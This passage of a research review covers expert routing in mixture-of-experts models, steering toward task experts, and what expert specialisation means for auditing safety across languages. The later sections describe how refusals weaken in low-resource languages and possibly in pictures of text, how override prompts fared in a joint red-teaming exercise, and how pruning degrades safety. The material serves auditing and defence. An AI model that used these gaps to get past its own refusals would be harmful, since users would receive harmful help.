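| Medicine | Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | Soft | 75.5% → 75.5% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS | 6 | Soft | 79.0% → 78.1% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The interventions are small. In Qwen3, the 22 mathematical experts are spread over 28 layers of 128 experts each, an average of less than one per layer.

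The gains varied widely between languages. Across the three models and ten languages other than English, mathematics scores rose in 22 of 30 cases, stayed the same in three and fell in five. The largest losses were 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3 and 2.8 for Chinese in GPT-OSS. Most of the gain in GPT-OSS came from Swahili (+9.6), German (+7.6) and Russian (+5.6), while the other seven languages gained about half a point on average. Low-resource languages gained more than the average in GPT-OSS (4.5 points) and slightly more in Qwen3 (1.9), but not in Phi-3.5-MoE (1.3).

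The paper gives two different results for Bengali in Qwen3. Its opening diagram shows a rise from 77.6% to 82.4%, but its results table shows a rise to only 79.6%. The smaller gain of 2.0 points is probably correct for this experiment, because the reported average of 78.0% fits the table, whereas a Bengali score of 82.4% would make the average 78.2%.

The choice of layers mattered more than the threshold or the strength of the boost. Bandarkar and colleagues report that extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle zone lowered performance significantly. Also activating multilingual experts in the first and last layers tended to cancel the gains.

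### Boosting experts that English and Chinese share

Chen and colleagues steer Qwen3 towards a broader set of experts. They run the English and Chinese versions of MGSM through the model and take the 20 most used experts per layer for each language. As in their earlier analysis, $W_i^{(\ell)}$ is language $\ell$'s share of an expert's routing frequency, but here they measure it on English and Chinese problems alone, so the two shares add up to 1. They keep the experts for which neither share exceeds 0.7. While the model answers questions in another language, they change the scores of these experts to

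$$g_i' = g_i + \lambda \, W_i^{(\ell)} \, |g_i|$$

where $\ell$ is the language they steer towards. An expert with a score of 5 and an English share of 0.6 gains $3\lambda$ when they steer towards English and $2\lambda$ when they steer towards Chinese. Both versions therefore boost the same experts and differ only in how much they boost each one.

They apply this in layers 10 to 39 and test it on the easiest level of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test.

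| Steering | Bengali | Swahili | French | Spanish | Japanese | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 52.8% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 82.4% | 84.8% | 80.8% |
| Towards English | +0.8 | +7.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Towards Chinese | −1.6 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that steering works best between languages that are close to each other. They point out that English helps French, Spanish and Swahili, which share its alphabet, while Chinese helps Japanese and English doesn't. But German, the closest relative of English in the table, gains nothing from English, and Chinese helps German, French and Spanish at least as much as it helps Japanese.

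These differences may also be tiny in absolute terms. The paper doesn't give the number of problems, but all the scores in this table are multiples of 0.8, which suggests 125 problems per language. If so, the effect of Chinese on Japanese is one extra correct answer, and steering towards English would add 14 correct answers out of 750, nine of them in Swahili.

Applying the method to the early or late layers lowers the average by 1.2 and 1.1 points respectively, with the largest losses in Swahili (3.2 and 5.6 points). Bandarkar and colleagues also find that steering works best in the middle layers. But their middle zone for Qwen3 ends at layer 35, while Chen and colleagues steer about five layers beyond that and still see a gain, so the exact boundary seems to depend on the method.

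### How reliable are the gains?

MGSM has 250 problems per language, so each is worth 0.4 points, and Bengali's gain of 2.0 points in Qwen3 is five problems. Any change to the router will make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If it flipped 20 of the 250 answers at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 problems, or 1.8 points, so most of the results for single languages could be noise.

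The averages are more reliable. Over 2,500 answers, the same assumption gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, compared with a gain of 1.5 in Qwen3. The real uncertainty is larger, because the answers are to the same 250 problems translated into ten languages, and a change that helps with one problem may help in several languages. Still, Bandarkar and colleagues report statistically significant gains across languages, and the average rises in all six combinations of model and task.

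This evidence is somewhat weaker because the researchers tuned the threshold and the method for each model. The best method also varied by task. Qwen3 did best with soft steering for mathematics and hard steering for medicine, while the reverse was true of GPT-OSS. Even if none of ten settings had a real effect, the best of them would show a gain of about 0.9 points on average by chance when tested on the same 2,500 answers. The risk of such a false gain is greatest if researchers choose the settings using the test questions themselves.

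Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by comparing accuracy across the target languages, and they report results at the best value. Accuracy fluctuated around the baseline when $\lambda$ was below 0.01, peaked at about 0.022 and fell steeply above 0.026. Such a narrow range is surprising, because at 0.026 the formula changes a score by less than 2%. Choosing $\lambda$ on one set of problems and testing it on another would show how much of the gain remains.

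### Does poor routing limit transfer?

Bandarkar and colleagues take their results as evidence that models transfer abilities less well between languages because they fail to activate the same task experts in every language. A simpler explanation is that these experts are good at mathematics and that using them more helps in any language.

English mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models when the same experts were boosted, which counts against the idea that using these experts more always helps. The transfer hypothesis explains the result better, since English already uses these experts as much as it needs to, and forcing more use displaces others. But the falls are small, with one problem lost in each of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS and six in Phi-3.5-MoE. English also starts at 88% or more, which leaves little room for improvement. In medicine, where English starts lower, its scores rose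 by 0.7 points in Qwen3, stayed the same in Phi-3.5-MoE and fell by 0.9 points in GPT-OSS.

A stronger test would compare languages with similar starting scores. If the problem is that some languages use the task experts too little, those that use them least before steering should gain the most from it. If the gain depends only on room for improvement, earlier use of these experts shouldn't affect it.

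Steering also changes only a small part of the routing that the hypothesis covers. It pushes a token towards one or two particular experts in a layer, and the router chooses the rest as before. A language can therefore benefit from steering while its overall routing remains quite unlike that of English. Measuring routing divergence from English before and after steering would show whether larger reductions in divergence accompany larger gains.

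Steering towards experts chosen from English data may also raise accuracy by making the model reason in English and so avoid the other language. Asking a model to use English as an intermediate language can improve its answers in other languages, and Qwen3 often solved French problems just as well after losing its late French experts, although it no longer answered in French. Reporting language consistency alongside accuracy would test this explanation. It is less likely to account for the medical results, since those questions only require the model to pick an option.

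Even if the hypothesis is right, the task experts account for only a small part of the gap between languages. Qwen3 averages 18.8 points lower on MGSM in other languages than in English, and steering recovers 1.5 of those points, or 8%. It recovers 13% of the gap in GPT-OSS and 4% in Phi-3.5-MoE. Better steering might recover more, but middle-layer experts can't make up for a question that the model failed to understand. Phi-3.5-MoE solves only 4.0% of problems in Telugu, and steering raises that to 4.4%. Similarly, when early experts were blocked, Qwen3 misread Swahili problems before the middle layers could help.

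The best-supported conclusion is that some experts a model uses for mathematics in English also help it with mathematics in other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues chose the experts from English text alone, yet boosting them helped in languages with different scripts and little training data. There is weaker evidence that the model normally uses these experts too little in other languages, and none so far that this is the main limit on transfer.

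### The same hypothesis for images

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, make a parallel argument about images. They turned the text of each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 into a high-resolution picture. Qwen3-VL solved 92.8% of the problems as text but 87.4% to 89.0% as pictures, depending on the pictures' visual complexity. For the problems it solved only as text, about 70% of the failures on the picture versions were errors in reasoning, and the rest came from misreading the picture.

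They first checked whether the model represents pictures and text in a common way. They showed it a picture of a digit, such as 3, followed by the text "+ 2 =". In one layer at a time, they subtracted the hidden state for the written digit 3 from the image tokens and added the hidden state for another digit:

$$h_{\text{image}}' = h_{\text{image}} - h_{3} + h_{4}$$

The change counted as successful if the model then answered 6 instead of 5, which happened more than 90% of the time in layers 8 to 42. This extends the semantic hub finding from dense models to a mixture-of-experts model, but only for single digits. Xu and colleagues conclude that a failure to connect images with text can't fully explain the errors.

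They then looked at routing and identified mathematical experts much as Bandarkar and colleagues did, by comparing GSM8K with general instructions. Most of these experts were in the middle layers. They identified visual experts by comparing the general instructions as text with pictures of the same text, and these experts were mostly in the early and late layers. Routing for the picture and text versions of a problem also diverged most in the early and late layers, the same U shape found in comparisons between languages. This comparison is better controlled than those based on photographs and captions because both versions contain the same words, but the result may not apply to pictures of anything other than text.

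In the middle layers, divergence was larger for the more complex pictures, and the model also solved fewer problems with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "routing distraction", in which pictures lead the router away from the experts that the reasoning requires. The correlation is weak evidence for this explanation, because it rests on three sets of pictures whose scores differ by only 1.6 points, or eight problems. Visual complexity could also cause both the divergence and the errors.

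### Steering vision models towards mathematical experts

To test the explanation, Xu and colleagues boosted the experts for each subject, using the same soft formula as Bandarkar and colleagues. They needed only 20 text examples to select the experts. Their six tests include pictures of written problems as well as diagrams and scenes. As a control, they also boosted the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer, which the studies of languages would benefit from doing too. The table shows average accuracy over the six tests.

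| Model | No steering | Random experts, soft | Subject experts, soft | Subject experts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 28.7% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.2% | 56.3% | 60.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.9% | 47.1% | 49.1% | 44.7% |

Boosting random experts lowered the average in every model, so the gains depend on which experts are boosted. Hard steering did the most damage in Llama 4 Scout, which routes each token to only one expert, so a forced expert replaces the one the router chose.

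Steering also works better when the experts suit the task. On MathVerse, a test with geometric figures and graphs, Qwen3-VL gained 1.9 points when the experts were chosen using the text version of the same test, but only 0.3 when they were chosen using the simple arithmetic of GSM8K. Llama 4 Scout gained 1.0 point with the first set and lost 1.0 with the second. Kimi-VL gained 3.2 points with the first and 1.9 with the second.

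The best layers to steer differ between models. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout did best when only the middle layers were steered, and adding the early layers made the results worse. In Kimi-VL, adding the early layers raised the average from 29.8% to 31.0%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its subject experts appearing earlier in the network.

As with languages, the gains don't prove that underuse of these experts caused the errors. On the pictures of MATH500 problems, steering raised Qwen3-VL's score from 88.2% to 89.4%, closing about a quarter of the gap with its score on text. Steering also helped on MathVerse, where the model already did better with images (69.3%) than with text alone (67.3%). Those two scores aren't fully comparable, because the text version leaves out some of what the figures show, but the gain could simply mean that more use of mathematical experts helps with mathematics.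 Boosting the same experts on the text version of MATH500 would be the equivalent of the English control. Xu and colleagues say that strict proof of causation would require more controlled interventions.

### An objection to choosing experts by frequency

Ge and colleagues criticise selecting experts by how often the router uses them, and cite Xu and colleagues' steering as an example. Ge and colleagues' removal experiments show that heavy use by image tokens does not reliably indicate which experts a model needs. In Qwen3-VL, they removed the 727 vision-exclusive experts together with the 727 least used ones, almost a quarter of all experts. No test score fell by more than 5 points, whereas removing a random quarter of the experts lowered the score on a test about small objects by 12 points.

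The objection has less force against the mathematical experts. Ge and colleagues tested experts that mainly process images, whereas Xu and colleagues boosted experts that the router selects more often for text about a subject than for general text. Boosting those experts improved the answers, which is evidence that they affect the output. Routing counts alone can't provide that evidence. In the study of languages, too, suppressing task experts in the middle layers caused a large drop in performance, so choosing experts by the difference in how often they are selected seems to have found some that affect performance.

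The objection is stronger against the distraction explanation. Xu and colleagues measured divergence only while the model processed the prompt, by comparing image tokens with text tokens. Ge and colleagues silenced every routed expert at image tokens in Qwen3-VL and did little harm, so sending those tokens to the wrong experts shouldn't do much harm either. The main exception was reading text in images, and the controlled experiments on distraction use pictures of text. Routing at image tokens could therefore matter for those pictures but have little effect on photographs.

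Researchers could resolve this by boosting the mathematical experts only at image tokens in one test, and only while the model writes its answer in another. If boosting at image tokens produced most of the gain, the image tokens would have been reaching the wrong experts. If boosting during the answer did, the gain would come from how the model reasons in text after reading the picture. The same comparison would work for Swahili, with the boost limited to either the question or the answer.

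## What expert specialisation means for auditing a model in each language

A safety auditor may check, for example, whether a language model refuses to help with a crime or reveals private information. A model that passes these checks in English may still behave differently in Bengali. The routing evidence helps predict where such differences are likely.

In the middle layers, the model routes a sentence and its translation to similar experts. Auditors who use English text to find an internal signal there, such as a pattern in the hidden states that marks a request as harmful, therefore have some reason to expect the same signal in Bengali. In the late layers, the model uses different experts for the two languages, and blocking one language's experts can make it answer in another language. An English test therefore gives little information about the experts that produce a Bengali answer.

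This argument is an inference, because the studies behind it measured comprehension, mathematics and translation, not refusals. It also depends on whether the late experts affect the decision to refuse or only the wording of the response. If they affect only the wording, differences between them should change grammar and vocabulary but not whether the model refuses. If they also affect the decision, a model could refuse a request in English and comply with it in Bengali.

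### A direct test with harmful requests

The most direct test so far comes from a preprint by Kompella and Mahajan (2026), *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Eighteen of its 19 layers have 128 experts each. They gave the model 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

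For each language $\ell$ and layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_{\ell,\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\ell,\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction that marks harmfulness in that language. At layer 11, the English direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those of the Indian languages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. A simple classifier identified the language of a text from its hidden states 99.6% of the time at layer 1, only 40% at layer 11, and 96% at the last layer. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

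The 0.90 figure may be slightly too high because all the directions come from translations of the same 100 pairs, so any peculiarity of those requests would appear in every language. Calculating the English direction from half the pairs and the Bengali direction from the other half would remove this effect.

Kompella and Mahajan also identified the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten experts with each Indian language, and the average Jaccard similarity was 0.43. At the last layer, it shared at most two, and the average was 0.03, close to the 0.04 or so that two random sets of ten experts would have. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, their second model, the overlap had a similar peak in the middle layers and also fell to chance level at the end.

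They suggest that this split could explain why a model's refusals fail in one language but not another. However, ranking experts by correlation always produces a top ten, even if harmfulness has no effect on routing. With 200 requests per language, chance alone would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a few of the 128 experts would stand out. The low overlap could therefore mean that each language has its own experts for harmful requests, or that routing in the last layer hardly depends on harmfulness. Selecting experts separately from two halves of the English requests would help to distinguish these explanations. If the two English sets of experts also overlapped little, the low overlap between languages would not be evidence of specialisation.

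The study offers some evidence on whether late layers make the decision to refuse or comply, or only express it. The difference between the hidden states of refusals and of compliant answers was almost at right angles to the harm signal in every layer, so recognising harm and producing a refusal are at least partly separate. This difference was small in the early layers and largest in the last one. But refusals and compliant answers use different words, so the difference would grow in the same way if the late layers only expressed the decision. Other results in the paper suggest that the decision is made by about layers 11 and 12, which fits better with the late layers only expressing it.

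Whatever the mechanism, Qwen3 complied with an average of 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. These figures rely on automated labels, mostly from another language model, without a large human check. The version of Qwen3 tested also doesn't write out its reasoning, so its results can't confirm the findings about how Sarvam reaches a refusal.

When Sarvam answers in an Indian language, it reasons mostly in English, so 90% to 95% of the characters in its written reasoning are basic Latin. An auditor who reads only English could follow much of this reasoning but would still need someone else to read the answer.

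### A weaker signal in low-resource languages

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two signals and ignores their strength, or length. In Sarvam, the harm signal at layer 11 had a length of 37.4 in English but 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. The model represents harmfulness in nearly the same direction in all six languages, but more weakly in the five Indian ones.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three dense models in 23 languages and found a similar weakening. They sorted the languages by their share of web text. The low-resource group consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

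| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |

They then scored each request by how far its hidden state lay along a harm direction taken from high-resource languages. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

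Suppose harmful English requests score 10 on average and harmless ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. A threshold of 7 catches 98% of the harmful requests. If the Bengali averages are 6.5 and 2, with the same standard deviation, a harmful request still outscores a harmless one 98% of the time, but the same threshold catches only 37% of harmful requests. Lowering it to 4.25 would raise that to 93%.

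Auditors who use an English-trained detector on hidden states should therefore set its threshold separately for each language. This may not take much data. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones often improved detection in the target language.

All three dense models refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, even though dense models have no routers. This weakens the case for blaming the refusal gap on expert routing. Separate experts in the late layers may still widen the gap in a mixture-of-experts model. To measure how much, researchers would have to compare dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on the same text.

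### Testing behaviour in every supported language

Because internal signals don't reliably predict refusals, the safest approach is to test the model's behaviour in each language it supports. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers then judged whether the responses were acceptable.

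On average, 85.1% of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. They also varied by type of prompt, which a single average for each language would hide. The models did worst on prompts that tried to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages, by up to 14 percentage points compared with the best of them.

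The exercise also compared human judgements with those of a language model, which auditors often use because it is cheaper. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when a response began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the language model judged it acceptable. Error rates this high could easily create or hide a ten-point gap between languages. If Kompella and Mahajan's judge made the same mistake, Qwen3's true compliance rate would be higher than they report.

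Translation can change what a prompt tests. One prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the Canadian team that judged the Cantonese responses noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language's culture and legal setting instead of translating them literally. They also advise running each test several times, since most of their own results come from a single run.

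A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that harmful responses from GPT-4o mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101 seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28. Auditors should check comprehension alongside refusals, for example by asking harmless questions on similar subjects. If the model can't answer those, its lack of harmful answers is weak evidence of safety, and an update that improves its Yoruba could make it more dangerous.

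A model can be safer in another language than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, and varies the language separately from the setting. A request about an American military site, for example, could appear in Korean, or in English with a Korean site in its place. When requests were disguised, models generally gave less harmful information in Korean than in English. When the same requests were made directly, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. An auditor who tested only disguised requests, or only direct ones, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which language is riskier.

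Detecting small differences between languages also requires many prompts. If a category has 100 independent prompts per language, an auditor would very probably detect a difference as large as the one between Qwen3's 7% and 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 7% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 1,350 prompts per language.

Refusals are also a narrow measure of safety. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual tests for checking only whether a model refuses or complies, which misses cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. Some official work has tested for more than refusals. In late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations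 Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*.

### Logging which experts a test set reaches

An auditor with access to the weights can also log routing during the tests and look for parts of the model that the tests barely use. *RACC* (2026) proposes a similar check based on hidden states. It groups safety-related hidden states into clusters, then measures how many clusters a test set reaches and how many pairs of concepts occur together.

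The simplest measure counts how many experts the test set activates at least once, but this count is nearly useless because it hardly distinguishes one test set from another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports that test sets typically activate more than 90% of experts. Even an expert that processes only one token in 10,000 has a 99% chance of being activated by a test set of 50,000 tokens.

A more useful measure would compare how often the test set and real Bengali conversations use each expert. If $q_i^{\text{test}}$ and $q_i^{\text{use}}$ are expert $i$'s shares of all selections in a layer, the overlap is

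$$O = \sum_i \min\left(q_i^{\text{test}},\, q_i^{\text{use}}\right)$$

The overlap is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two have no experts in common. Suppose an English test set uses a layer's four experts in the proportions 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, while Bengali conversations use them in the proportions 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The test set reaches every expert, but the overlap is only 0.4. The last expert handles half of all selections in Bengali but only a tenth in the English test set.

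An auditor could calculate the overlap for each layer and compare it with the overlap between two samples of Bengali conversations, which would be slightly below 1 because of sampling noise. If the first overlap is much lower than the second, that would be a reason to add Bengali prompts. The log should include the model's answers as well as the prompts, because routing can change once the model starts to write.

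This use of routing logs is an inference from the studies of specialisation. None of the papers discussed here tests whether a test set with a higher overlap finds more safety failures. A low overlap may not matter, since models can often work without experts they use heavily. A high overlap doesn't make a test thorough, because the effect of an expert may depend on which others run with it. Selecting 8 of 128 experts allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in a single layer, and no test set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

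Outsiders can't do any of this with closed models, because companies don't usually release the weights or routing records. Outsiders can still test behaviour in each language, as the government institutes did. The company could log the routing itself and publish the overlap for each language, but outsiders couldn't independently check the figures.

### Choosing languages for closer testing

Auditors rarely have enough native speakers to examine every language equally, but routing could help them decide which languages to examine first. Bar Joseph and colleagues propose uneven expert use as a sign that a model handles a language poorly, since Hebrew and Japanese tokens are concentrated on a few experts in the last layers. Routing that diverges strongly from English routing in the middle layers is another possible warning sign, as it tends to accompany weaker reading comprehension.

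Both signs concern how well a model handles a language, and their link with safety is an inference. Before flagging a language, an auditor should also rule out tokenisation and chance as explanations. Bar Joseph and colleagues check for tokenisation by comparing tokens per character, and for chance by comparing the two halves of each language's text.

Unusual routing is a reason to test a language more, but a language with ordinary routing shouldn't be tested any less. Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, yet they were among the worst-performing languages in the joint exercise when prompts tried to override a model's instructions. Training can also spread a language over more experts without making the model better at it.

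### Repeating the tests after pruning

Developers often publish smaller versions of a model with some of its experts removed. Audit results for the original model can then remain valid in one language but not in another. Rasymas and Kvedaras removed a quarter of Qwen3's experts, using English parliamentary debates to decide which ones. The model's reading comprehension score fell by one point to 93.3% in English, but from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing.

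They used a pruning method called REAP, which gives each expert a score based on the calibration tokens $X_i$ that reach it:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|} \sum_{x \in X_i} \alpha_i(x)\, \|f_i(x)\|$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the expert's weight and $\|f_i(x)\|$ is the size of its output. Suppose an expert has an average weight of 0.4 on Lithuanian tokens and 0.05 on the few English tokens that reach it, with outputs of size 2 in both cases. It scores 0.8 with Lithuanian calibration text and 0.1 with English text, so it is much more likely to be removed if the calibration text is English.

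English test scores showed little of the damage that pruning did to Lithuanian. Rasymas and Kvedaras pruned each of four models by a quarter, once with each of two kinds of English text. In five of the eight cases, English comprehension stayed within two points of the original while Lithuanian fell by 19.3 to 67.6 points. Multiple-choice scores also understated the damage. The pruned models picked the right Lithuanian answer 58.9% of the time on average, but gave it a probability above one half only 44.2% of the time.

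Routing records from the original model can give an early warning. The experts pruned using English calibration had received 20.2% of Lithuanian selections and 13.6% of English ones. Across all 24 models pruned by a quarter, those that lost a larger share of Lithuanian routing also tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But among the models calibrated on English, the extra share of routing lost in Lithuanian didn't predict how much more accuracy fell in Lithuanian than in English. Gemma 4 lost the largest share of Lithuanian routing in one case and still did better than Qwen3. An auditor could use the lost share to decide which languages to retest first, but not to estimate how much accuracy they lost.

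Salim, Wu and colleagues advise developers to check the pruned model on tasks in the target language, even for high-resource languages, where calibrating on English data tends to do less harm (*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*).

These comparisons between calibration languages measured ability, not safety. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents another pruning method, warns that removing experts can change safety-related responses even when overall task scores hold up, and calls for separate safety tests. *SafeStart* (2026) cites evidence that compressing mixture-of-experts models makes them less safe, and studies how much less safe they become when they run fewer experts per token to save time. These findings suggest that a pruned model could keep refusing harmful requests in English while refusing them less reliably in Lithuanian or Bengali, though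 none of these studies tested this.

A provider can reduce the number of active experts without changing the published weights. Auditors should therefore test the model as users receive it and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes how it runs. For languages other than English, the tests should have the model write answers. When Rasymas and Kvedaras used English text to choose which half of the experts to remove, 59.4% of translations into Lithuanian contained more English words than Lithuanian. Pruned models also invented words and failed to stop writing, which a multiple-choice test can't show.

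### Requests that arrive as pictures of text

A user can also submit a request as a screenshot or photograph of text. This partly resembles a change of language, since Xu and colleagues found the same U-shaped divergence between typed text and text in images in Qwen3-VL. A signal for harmful requests in the middle layers might therefore carry over from typed text to images, although nobody has shown this for harmfulness in these models.

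The parallel is weaker for the answer, because a model that reads a Bengali request in a picture still answers in text. If it answers in Bengali, it probably uses much the same late experts as it would after a typed request. The greater risk is in processing the input, where the model might, as with a low-resource language, understand the request well enough to answer it but represent its harmfulness too weakly to refuse.

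Reading text in images is also the only ability for which all three models that Ge and colleagues tested needed experts at image tokens. Tests with photographs of objects could therefore miss damage to a model's ability to read a request in an image. Pruning a model with typed text or ordinary photographs as calibration data might remove experts it needs for this, so auditors should also repeat tests with text in images after pruning.

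There is some evidence that images can weaken safeguards. Lee and colleagues cite KSAFE-MM, a Korean benchmark in which prompts adapted to Korean culture drew more harmful responses than generic ones, especially when they relied on images. But the images weren't necessarily pictures of text, and the benchmark used new questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

A cleaner test would present the same harmful requests as typed text and as pictures of text, in each supported language. The auditor would first ask the model to copy out harmless text from pictures, to check that it can read the script. If the model reads Bengali in pictures accurately but refuses fewer requests in pictures than in typed text, the safeguard has failed to carry over to pictures. If it can't read the text, the absence of harmful answers is not evidence that the safeguard works.
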